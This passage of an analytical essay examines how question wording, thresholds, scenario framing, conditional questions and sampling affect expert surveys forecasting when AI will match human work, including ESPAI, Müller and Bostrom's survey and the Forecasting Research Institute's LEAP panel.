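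The two answers also moved together between 2022 and 2023. Among people on the fixed-probabilities form, the 50% date came about 32 years closer for the late occupation and about 38 years closer for all occupations. The date for HLMI moved by about 12 years, and the date for truck drivers hardly changed. These averages exclude the most extreme answers, and their uncertainty is large (roughly 5 to 59 years for the late occupation and 13 to 62 for all occupations). Still, the pattern is what one would expect if respondents base their FAOL forecast on the hardest job.

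AI Impacts concluded in 2016 that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecast. That may well be right, but the survey's design doesn't establish it, because everyone who was asked about all occupations had first answered questions about specific jobs, and no one was asked about all tasks straight after those questions.

The word "all" could explain the gap without any effect from the earlier questions only if people look for the hardest case when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks. If 700 occupations each had a 99% chance of being automatable by some year, and the chances were independent, the chance that all of them were would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. Real occupations are far from independent, because one general advance could affect hundreds at once, but some of the effect would remain. The same reasoning applies to HLMI, which also contains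 an "all". Because there are many more tasks than occupations, it should make HLMI the later of the two.

They may well not bother. In 2023 the combined forecasts put HLMI before a machine's solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which is one task among all the others. (This need not mean that any individual was inconsistent, since most people who forecast HLMI never saw the mathematics question. Nor does anyone know whether humans could solve every such problem.)

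The last occupation to be automated can't account for the whole gap, though, because even a single occupation can be forecast later than HLMI. AI researcher was later than HLMI in the 2016 medians, and both AI researcher and surgeon were later in the combined forecasts for 2023. Neither question contains the word "all", and respondents answered both before they had to think of an occupation that would be automated late. Simply asking about an occupation seems to make the forecast later.

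*high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* offers a related explanation: respondents unsure what "all tasks" covers may treat the tasks they have just seen as typical, and most of those were fairly easy. This requires respondents to have seen the narrow tasks before the HLMI question, as the post says they did. But Grace and colleagues list the 2016 questions in roughly the order in which people answered them, with HLMI first and the narrow tasks sixth. For any round in which the tasks did come first, the post suggests checking whether people whose random handful of tasks was harder gave later HLMI dates, as the explanation predicts.

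### Physical work, adoption and the meaning of "task"

An earlier version of the paper on the 2023 round, quoted in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, raised two further possibilities based on the organisers' experience of testing the questions. People might think of physical manipulation when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They might also take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, although the organisers tell them not to.

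The jobs that respondents named in 2023 as late to be automated don't fit well with the idea that the gap comes from physical work. People may not picture robots coping with cluttered rooms and delicate objects when they read "high-level machine intelligence", but the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Next came the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56) and management (49). Healthcare and laboratory science involve skilled hands, but computer work and management mostly don't. The 2016 table also places AI researchers well after surgeons. Either these respondents think intellectual work is the hardest part of full automation, or their answers reflect a high opinion of their own profession.

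A smaller piece of evidence comes from Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, which used an HLMI question almost identical to ESPAI's. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, AI experts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, and robotics experts gave the same chance by 2065. If neglect of physical work made HLMI forecasts much too early, robotics experts should have given a much later date than AI experts. Their date was only four years later, although they too could have read "task" as a mental task.

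People do confuse feasibility with adoption, as the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues did when it described FAOL. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a laboratory result. But this confusion could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected employers to keep hiring people for about 50 years after machines had become both better and cheaper. It is also hard to see why it would lead respondents to forecast such a late date for automating AI researchers, since AI companies would presumably be quick to adopt automated ones.

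The post's best guess is that the two forecasts differ because of what respondents imagine a task to be. If they imagine narrow, clearly specified tasks, every task is a lower bar than every occupation, and the forecasts don't contradict each other. This would explain why respondents put single occupations after HLMI, which neither the late-job question nor the word "all" can explain. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody has reported asking HLMI respondents what they took "task" to mean.

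Labour economists have also found that the choice between tasks and occupations matters, but in their research considering whole occupations made automation look easier, not harder as in ESPAI. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts whether whole occupations could be automated, then trained a classifier on those judgments and on descriptions of each job (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025). They found that 47% of US occupations were at high risk. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn took account of the different tasks within each occupation, the share at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% across OECD countries (*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, 2026).

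These results are different quantities, a share of jobs and a date, and the methods have little in common. Still, the contrast is evidence against a simple rule that asking about occupations makes people cautious. Both results may arise because people become more cautious when a question makes them think about the parts of work that are hard to automate. A list of tasks does this for someone who would otherwise judge a job by its title, and asking which job will be automated last does it for someone who would otherwise think about AI in general.

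Different respondents may also have read FAOL differently. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that people's fitted curves gave for 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers fell into two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. On the fixed-probabilities form, 15% of FAOL respondents put the 50% date at most 20 years away (the HLMI median was 20 years), and another 15% put it at least 200 years away. Perhaps the first group treated the two events as equivalent and the second thought of some job that would be extremely hard for machines to master. But people who read the question the same way could also disagree this much.

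### A factorial experiment

The existing data can't separate these causes, because several features change at once. Let O be the effect of replacing tasks with occupations, L the effect of the earlier questions about jobs, OL any extra effect when the two occur together, and S the effect of the instruction about science. All that ESPAI measures is:

gap = O + L + OL − S

That is one equation with four unknowns. A factorial experiment would solve the problem by giving respondents every combination of the features at random. There are four features to vary:

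- the event is "every task" or "every occupation";
- the instruction about science is present or absent;
- the questions about four named jobs come first or don't;
- the request to name a late case comes first or doesn't (a late occupation for half the people who get it and a late task for the other half).

This makes 16 versions, ignoring the split in the last item. ESPAI 2023 collected 2,488 usable answers to its two questions, which would put about 155 people in each version. But each comparison would use many more people, because everyone contributes to the estimate for every feature. To measure the effect of the instruction, for example, analysts would compare the 1,244 people who got it with the 1,244 who didn't. Organisers could also randomly give fixed-years respondents a last date of either 40 or 50 years. Analysts should compare median dates or ranks instead of averages, since a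 few answers of "never" would dominate an average.

| Main cause of the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Hard cases coming to mind | The earlier questions delay both events, and without them the gap nearly disappears |
| Expected disruption | Removing the instruction delays both events |
| A narrow idea of "task" | Occupations get later dates even when no other questions come first |
| Confusion with adoption, or neglect of physical work | The same as for a narrow idea of "task" |

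The last two rows predict the same result, so a second experiment would have to separate them. Organisers could tell some HLMI respondents that a whole occupation counts as one task, and tell others that physical work is included. If the first instruction moved the HLMI date towards the FAOL date and the second didn't, the meaning of "task" would be the more likely cause. To test the effect of adoption, it would be better to ask FAOL respondents for two dates, one when machines could do every job and one when employers have replaced the workers. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* warns that most people won't read a longer definition carefully. Two questions are harder to miss than another sentence of explanation.

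The post also suggests asking some people about both events. Their first answers would still allow a clean comparison, and their second answers would show whether they notice that one event seems to imply the other. The gap would look like a framing effect if most people gave the same date for both events once they saw them together, but like a real difference in meaning if they kept the dates decades apart and could explain why.

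### From most work to all of it

Other surveys set a threshold lower than "all", which ought to give an earlier date. The best evidence that it does comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI*, for which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked the same people about several thresholds. They surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and explained that jobs consist of tasks, so an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Respondents forecast when AI systems could do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical human.

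| Share of paid tasks | Median years to 10%, 50% and 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 50%, by any collection of systems | 5, 10 and 28.5 |
| 90%, by any collection of systems | 10, 25 and 50 |
| 90%, by one broadly capable system | 15, 32.5 and 60 |
| 99%, by any collection of systems | 25, 50 and 99 |
| 99%, by one broadly capable system | 30, 50 and 100 |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the median time to a 50% chance, from 25 to 50 years. Requiring a single system to do all the tasks mattered less, adding 7.5 years at the 90% threshold and nothing at 99%. The higher threshold also produced more answers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated as "never". All fifteen people who gave such an answer did so for 99% of tasks, but only six did for 90% and five for 50% when any collection of systems counted.

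The same people answered every question, so differences between groups can't explain these results. The order might have had some influence, because the questions went from the lowest threshold to the highest and respondents could see that each date should be later than the last. On a separate question, respondents thought that AI could do 40% of tasks in five years and 60% in ten. A straight line between those figures puts half of all tasks at seven or eight years, fairly close to the ten years they gave when asked directly when AI could do half.

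Forecasts for "all" tasks could depend heavily on how literally people take the word. In the 2018 answers, going from 90% of tasks to 99% takes another 25 years. If each further tenfold cut in the tasks left for humans took as long, machines would reach 99.9% after 75 years and 99.99% after 100, though nobody asked about those thresholds and the pattern needn't continue. In 2016 the median HLMI respondent on the fixed-probabilities form said 40 years, which lies between the 2018 answers for 90% and 99%. The median for all occupations was 90 years, far beyond the 99% answer. Perhaps people read "every task" as "nearly every task" but took "all occupations" literally.

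Comparisons between separate surveys are harder to interpret. Müller and Bostrom got a median of 2040 for most professions. The most comparable ESPAI figure is the raw fixed-probabilities median, which AI Impacts gives as 2057, rather than the published 2061, because the raw median comes from the same answer format and the same kind of calculation. Both surveys also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The ESPAI median is 17 years later, as expected, since HLMI is the more demanding event. But the surveys had different respondents and took place more than three years apart. The gap is only seven years if ESPAI is compared with the hundred most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who gave a median of 2050.

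Zhang and colleagues used two wordings in 2019. New respondents got the 90% threshold, and their combined date was 2060. People who had also taken part in 2016 got the older, stricter "every task" wording, and their date was 2076. The 16-year gap is not a reliable measure of the wording's effect, because the second group had only 49 people and was already slightly more sceptical than average in 2016, when its date was 2062 and the full sample's was 2058. The survey could have measured the threshold's effect directly by assigning the wordings at random.

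The wording also complicates the finding that expert opinion was stable between 2016 and 2019, because the event defined in 2019 was easier to achieve. If a lower threshold leads people to give earlier dates, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, then forecasts for the same event may have moved later in those three years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says more generally that such changes make much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with ESPAI.

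### Physical scope, cost and the human standard

The threshold is only one of the ways in which the definitions differ:

| Survey | Share of work | Human standard | Cost limit | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | None | Not excluded |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Not excluded |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | Typical human | None | Not excluded |
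| Zhang and colleagues | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | None | Not excluded |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Professional at the 90th percentile | Up to five times the cost of human labour | Excluded |

One definition is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as demanding in every column. By this test, HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's event and Zhang and colleagues' event. It can't be ranked against LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence, which is less demanding on physical scope, cost and share of tasks but more demanding on the quality of the work. The LEAP system must also be commercially available, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. A later LEAP date would therefore not show that its panelists are more sceptical than ESPAI's respondents.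 The LEAP panelists were also predicting what a panel would agree on, which makes the dates even harder to compare.

Small changes in wording can also alter the LEAP event. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's report compares the system with a 90th-percentile professional as of 2025, but a footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, with no mention of cost. A system that outperforms nine in ten accountants could meet the first description but not the second.

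The cost limit matters most for questions about employment. A system that did a lawyer's work at three times the lawyer's cost could count towards LEAP's event but not towards HLMI. A system a hundred times as expensive as a human could count under the three definitions with no cost limit. Such a system would be good evidence of what the technology can do, but very little help in predicting whether lawyers will keep their jobs. None of these surveys randomly varied the cost limit or the exclusion of physical work, so there is no direct estimate of how many years either shifts the forecasts.

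Some forecasters now define the event by a decision instead of a share of tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, put AI researchers among the last to be automated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are a small team writing in November 2026, so the difference could come from the people, the date or the definition. Their definition avoids the dispute over whether a job is more than its tasks, because a company deciding whether to dismiss its researchers would have to consider planning and coordination as well as individual experiments.

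## Scenarios, conditional questions and predictions of what a panel will say

ESPAI respondents forecast when machines will cross a threshold of progress. LEAP panelists have also compared descriptions of whole futures. Some LEAP questions apply only if a particular future comes about, and for others, a later vote of the panel decides what happened.

### Three futures for 2030

In the first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though not as fast as most people. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Under rapid progress, no freelance software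 engineer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. As in ESPAI, respondents were asked to consider what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the question that came with these descriptions. Panelists had to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. In the original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute reported the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Its announcement went further and called it the chance of a rapid scenario.

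A scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true. If slow, moderate and rapid are 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, a world at 2.6 matches "rapid" best, even though AI can't yet do what the description says. A forecaster could therefore give "rapid" a 15% chance of being the best match (anything above 2.5) but only a 5% chance of happening (reaching 3). Anyone who expects AI to make no progress has to choose "slow", so the 28% includes worlds in which no household robot can load a dishwasher. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, agreed that the institute should have included the "best matching" qualification.

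Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Bouchard would put the chance of AI reaching that scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and pointed out that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. If panelists took the three descriptions as the range of reasonable opinion, they may have spread their answers across that range, much as ESPAI respondents may anchor on the years they are offered. Murphy replied to Bouchard that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

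Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, argued that the answers showed little sign of bias, since respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%. Bouchard answered that nobody can tell from the results of one version how much the wording matters. That seems right, because anchoring would also produce a fairly even spread over three options. But the software part of the slow scenario was probably not far above what panelists expected. In spring 2026, the institute's median expert forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, a higher success rate than the slow scenario's "roughly half".

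The institute could test the objection by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves after 2025. If panelists have settled views, the new option should take votes only from "slow". If the forecasts for "moderate" and "rapid" also fall, the list of options influenced the answers. Murphy is concerned that such additions make surveys longer, which leads people to answer less carefully.

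More detailed descriptions may not help much. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, worked with the institute on a pilot survey about AI progress becoming three times faster. They defined this acceleration as carefully as they could, in terms of growth in effective computing power, but still found signs in the written answers that some participants had understood it differently.

### Why a 23% share of votes is not a 23% chance

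The 23% wasn't a probability of any kind. Panelists had predicted a share of votes, and the share a person expects depends on how reliable they think the voters will be. Let p be the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who will choose it if it isn't:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
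|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the panel completely | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Expects many panelists to exaggerate | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Expects many panelists to be hard to impress | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

All three would write 23%, although one thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as another does. Bouchard compares this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

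Bouchard couldn't persuade the institute of this point, but titotal, another writer on the forum, did. titotal noticed that the institute had mixed up three questions. Panelists had predicted the share of votes for "rapid", but a footnote in the report described their answers as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should give a 36% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

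The best answer to the question about shares also depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards people for giving the average share they expect, as in the table. If it used absolute error, people should give the median share, and the forecaster who trusts the panel completely should write 0%, because they think a share of zero is more likely than not.

Probably few panelists reasoned this way. The question ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what respondents had to predict. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later admitted he had misread it. If others did too, the 23% is an average of some people's vote shares and other people's probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

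Even panelists who read the question correctly had to predict their colleagues' judgment, which people can do badly. Dreksler and colleagues asked 269 AI researchers to guess their own group's median probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The median guess was 50%, but the group's actual median was 25%. LEAP panelists may do better, because their colleagues in 2030 will be judging systems that already exist, whereas these researchers were predicting their peers' forecasts.

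The institute's main defence is that it wants to score its forecasters, and a vote has a definite result even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the format separates a person's views from the panel's, so even a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what his peers will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. A 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

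Karger added that the point didn't much affect the report's findings, since several pieces of evidence supported each one. titotal agreed that one question out of 18 didn't undermine the rest, but noted that few of the others were about AI progress in general and that the institute had cited this one twice in its announcement. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both texts, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

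The defence justifies asking a question that can be scored, but not treating the answer as a probability of rapid progress. The corrected sentence is accurate, but it leaves out the number most readers wanted. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking how likely the panel is to choose each one and how many panelists would agree if it came true. The first question shows what respondents believe, and the institute can score the answers to the other two.

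*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a better wording in a survey that began in October 2025, before the criticism appeared. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of a future panel of experts, and reminded respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. With this wording, the three forecasters in the table would give different answers (23%, 5% and 40%), provided the votes for the other two scenarios are divided.

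Economists in this survey gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The figure for rapid progress is lower than LEAP's 23%, as one would expect if LEAP panelists had allowed for some colleagues choosing "rapid" by mistake. But the two surveys had different respondents, and Karger and colleagues also showed the economists the average LEAP answers from June 2025. Those answers were vote shares, so the economists saw a reference point that measured something different from what they were asked to estimate.

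### Forecasts that assume a scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the same scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. In the next survey, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

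Conditional questions let people who disagree about the speed of AI progress answer the same question about its consequences. Karger and colleagues used them to find out why experts' forecasts of the economy in 2050 differ. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

Conditional forecasts can also limit the error from a badly worded scenario question. Suppose the probability of rapid progress should be 14% instead of 23%, with the difference going to slow progress. With the experts' conditional estimates of 5% and 1%, the overall risk of catastrophe by 2050 would change by only 0.36 percentage points (0.09 × 4).

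The difference between the two conditional forecasts isn't the effect of speeding AI up, though, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more international rivalry, and forecasters may take that into account. The institute writes only that the comparison partially identifies the added risk.

People also have trouble keeping conditional and unconditional answers consistent. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, a person's overall median forecast must lie between their lowest and highest conditional medians. Karger and colleagues checked for this and invited people to correct their answers, but still excluded 140 of 401 members of the public from their main chart of GDP growth, compared with only 5 of 69 economists.

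### Artificial general intelligence in two steps

In 2026, LEAP asked first how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then in which year they will agree if they do. Here the first answer is a probability, because it is about whether a majority will agree, not what share of panelists will.

The two steps also let people express their doubts. The median expert's answer of 80% leaves a 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, whereas hardly anyone in ESPAI 2023 typed "never" for full automation of labor.

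The disadvantage is that the year is easy to quote without its condition. The institute's own heading reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds like a 50% chance by that date, although the overall chance is only about 40%. The same multiplication by 0.8 works for the other dates:

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
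| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance. Their conditional median was 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

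The same adjustment applies to a question about serious harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If such an event occurred, they thought there was a 50% chance it would be by 2035. Together, these answers imply about a 31% chance by 2035.

All of these calculations multiply one median by another, and the result need not be the median of what individuals believe. Imagine three panelists whose chances of agreement before 2100 are 30%, 80% and 99%. Their chances of it coming by 2050, if it comes at all, are 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the true median depends on who gave which answers:

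| How the answers go together | Each panelist's overall chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30% with 10%, 80% with 50%, 99% with 90% | 3%, 40%, 89% | 40% |
| 80% with 10%, 30% with 50%, 99% with 90% | 8%, 15%, 89% | 15% |
| 30% with 10%, 99% with 50%, 80% with 90% | 3%, 50%, 72% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians works in the first row because the people who think agreement more likely also expect it sooner. That is probably true of LEAP panelists on the whole. There must be exceptions, such as people who are nearly certain of artificial general intelligence but expect it late in the century. The institute has both answers from each panelist, so it could multiply each person's pair and publish the median product.

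The panel vote is also harder to justify here than in the question about 2030. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year survey, so a vote in 2050 would need a panel that nobody has recruited yet. Today's panelists have to guess who its members will be and how easily they will be convinced. The institute also won't be able to score most of the forecasts for decades.

### Examples and reference figures

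A much larger effect appeared in an earlier study by the institute, published in 2023, about human extinction rather than timing. As Bouchard describes it, when members of the public gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some other events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Because the format changed and the examples were added at the same time, these two medians don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

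People who have never thought about the probability of extinction may write 5% to mean "very unlikely". Seeing the odds of a lightning strike can help them understand how small a probability can be. AI experts are more used to small probabilities and have thought more about AI, so such examples might influence them less. But the form in which ESPAI asked for answers affected researchers despite their expertise, as well as workers on Mechanical Turk.

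Murphy objected that Bouchard was treating a difficulty in measuring very low probabilities as if it applied to framing in general. The objection is reasonable for median dates. If the odds of an event with a 50% chance changed by the same factor as in the extinction study, its probability would drop to about 1 in 790,000, and no one expects a list of examples to lower a forecast for 2050 that much. The early part of a forecast may be more vulnerable, since an expert who gives full automation of labor a 1% chance within ten years might give a far smaller number after seeing the odds of familiar rare events.

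Reference figures could also affect more ordinary forecasts. When LEAP panelists predicted what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, they saw a current estimate of 2%. A later version of the source study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%, nine times the figure they saw and about four times the revised one. Seeing the higher figure might have led the experts to forecast well over 30% if they were thinking in terms of growth from the present, but it would have made no difference if they had a particular level in mind.

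Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP was including tests of framing and of the conditions in which people answer, and that the institute would share more later. The institute's posts on the three surveys from April to July 2026 give no results from these tests, so the size of framing effects in LEAP is still unknown. The institute could easily measure a framing effect with the work-hours question by showing half the panel 2% and the other half 4.1%.

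## Who is invited and who answers

The published forecasts from ESPAI 2023 come from the 15% of invited researchers who replied, all of whom had published at one of six venues. The forecast dates might have been different if the survey had invited other people, or if the remaining 85% had replied.

### The lists

ESPAI's organisers choose whom to invite by publication record, so they do not have to judge who counts as an expert. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 1,607 of the messages bounced. Anyone can check such a list, but it gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it leaves out engineers who build large models without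 publishing. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that future surveys look specifically at researchers developing frontier systems.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups with different outlooks. They described attendees of the two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The conference on the philosophy and theory of AI drew mostly theorists, who were often critical of claims that progress would be easy. The hundred most cited authors were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

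A hand-picked panel such as LEAP's can include exactly the people a policymaker wants to hear from. But outsiders have to trust the organisers' judgment about whom to approach, and they can't check it from the response rate. Surveys could also invite leaders of AI safety organisations, who have probably thought more than most conference authors about when advanced AI will arrive. But some of these leaders may have entered the field because they already expected it to arrive soon.

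Whom to invite depends on what the survey is for. ESPAI's invitation list works well for finding out what publishing AI researchers believe. If the goal is to predict when machines will be able to do every task, we have no particular reason to weight every author equally, and only forecasts whose dates have passed can show which group deserves more weight.

### Differences between groups in the same survey

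Müller and Bostrom asked all four of their groups the same questions within about six months, so wording can't explain differences between the groups' answers.

| Group | Response rate | Median year for 10%, 50%, 90% | Mean chance of existential catastrophe, if the machines are built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 49% | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 65% | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 24% |
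| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 6% |
| Hundred most cited authors | 29% | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 8% |

The AGI attendees gave the earliest date for a 50% chance, but it was only eight to ten years before the other groups' dates. The four groups' dates for a 10% chance were within four years of each other. The Greek researchers gave the earliest date for a 10% chance and the latest for a 90% chance. The groups disagreed much more about the probability of catastrophe, which the AGI attendees put four times as high as the Greek researchers did.

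The overall median of 2040 matches the AGI attendees' median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The AGI attendees had a large influence because their response rate was so high. The published group means give a rough estimate of this effect. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied moves the mean year for a 50% chance from 2081 to 2087. This correction assumes that the people who replied were typical of their group, which may not be true where only one in ten replied.

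The largest group difference in ESPAI is between regions. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, the Asia group expected it 11 years sooner than all other respondents combined. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 comparison group also includes people who studied in Europe and other regions, but the Asia group's forecasts were significantly earlier than the North America group's in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

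The choice of publication venue made almost no difference to the forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the original venues, NeurIPS or ICML, with those who had published only at the four venues added in 2023. The two groups' forecasts of the year with a 50% chance of HLMI differed by three months. Their FAOL forecasts differed by six years, which is small for an event that the combined forecast put 93 years away. Forecasts for superhuman play on all Atari games differed by four and a half years and those for telephone banking by 16 months, but forecasts for every other milestone compared differed by less than seven months.

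This is good evidence that adding more technical conferences would not change the forecast much, but it doesn't show whether inviting people from outside technical AI research would. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the organisers for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics.

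Seniority doesn't seem to matter much either. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023. But the citation analysis covered only 229 people, in four groups of 53 to 63, so it could easily have missed a difference of several years between the groups' forecasts.

As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the choice of group has affected forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive less than forecasts of how dangerous it will be. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters' and experts' median dates for when the panel would agree that AGI exists were only three years apart. But Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

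### Differences between groups in separate surveys

Comparing separate surveys makes it much harder to learn how groups differ. Müller and Bostrom describe two earlier polls of people much like their AGI attendees. In 2009, 21 attendees of an AGI conference gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. In 2011, 35 people at another conference, with significant overlap between the two groups, gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. The AGI attendees of 2012 then gave 2040 for a machine that could do most professions. These answers came from roughly one community, but their dates span ten years, as much as the medians of Müller and Bostrom's four groups.

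The same problem affects comparisons between ESPAI and forecasts by people who work on AI safety. Grace and colleagues list two such forecasts, a median of 2040 from Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and of 2060 from Holden Karnofsky in 2021. ESPAI's date for HLMI in 2022 was 2060, 20 years later than Cotra's and the same as Karnofsky's. These dates don't reliably show whether safety experts expect advanced AI sooner than other researchers do, because some of the forecasts in the list are about artificial general intelligence and others about transformative AI, which could change the economy without being general.

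Safety leaders surveyed in 2026 would also have seen three more years of progress than the people who answered ESPAI in 2023. To learn whether safety leaders really differ from conference authors, organisers would have to send both groups the same questions in the same month.

### How much the missing answers could matter

Suppose a share r of the people invited reply. Let R be their average answer and N the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone invited is rR + (1 − r)N, so the error from using only the replies is:

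R − [rR + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Nonresponse bias in an average is the share of people who don't reply, multiplied by the difference between their average answer and that of the people who do. This formula applies to ESPAI's published curves because the height of a curve in any year is an average of individual probabilities. In 2023 the nonresponse share was 85%, so for the average probability to be wrong by 10 percentage points, nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents by about 12 points (10 ÷ 0.85). For example, if nonrespondents would have given HLMI an average chance of 38% by 2047, the average for everyone invited would be 40%, not the published 50%.

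A 12-point difference in response rates is not large, but it could raise a survey's average forecast from 40% to 50%. If some researchers give HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and the rest give it 20%, an average of 40% across all researchers means that a third of them are in the first group. The published average would be 50% if about 23% of the first group replied, compared with 11% of the second.

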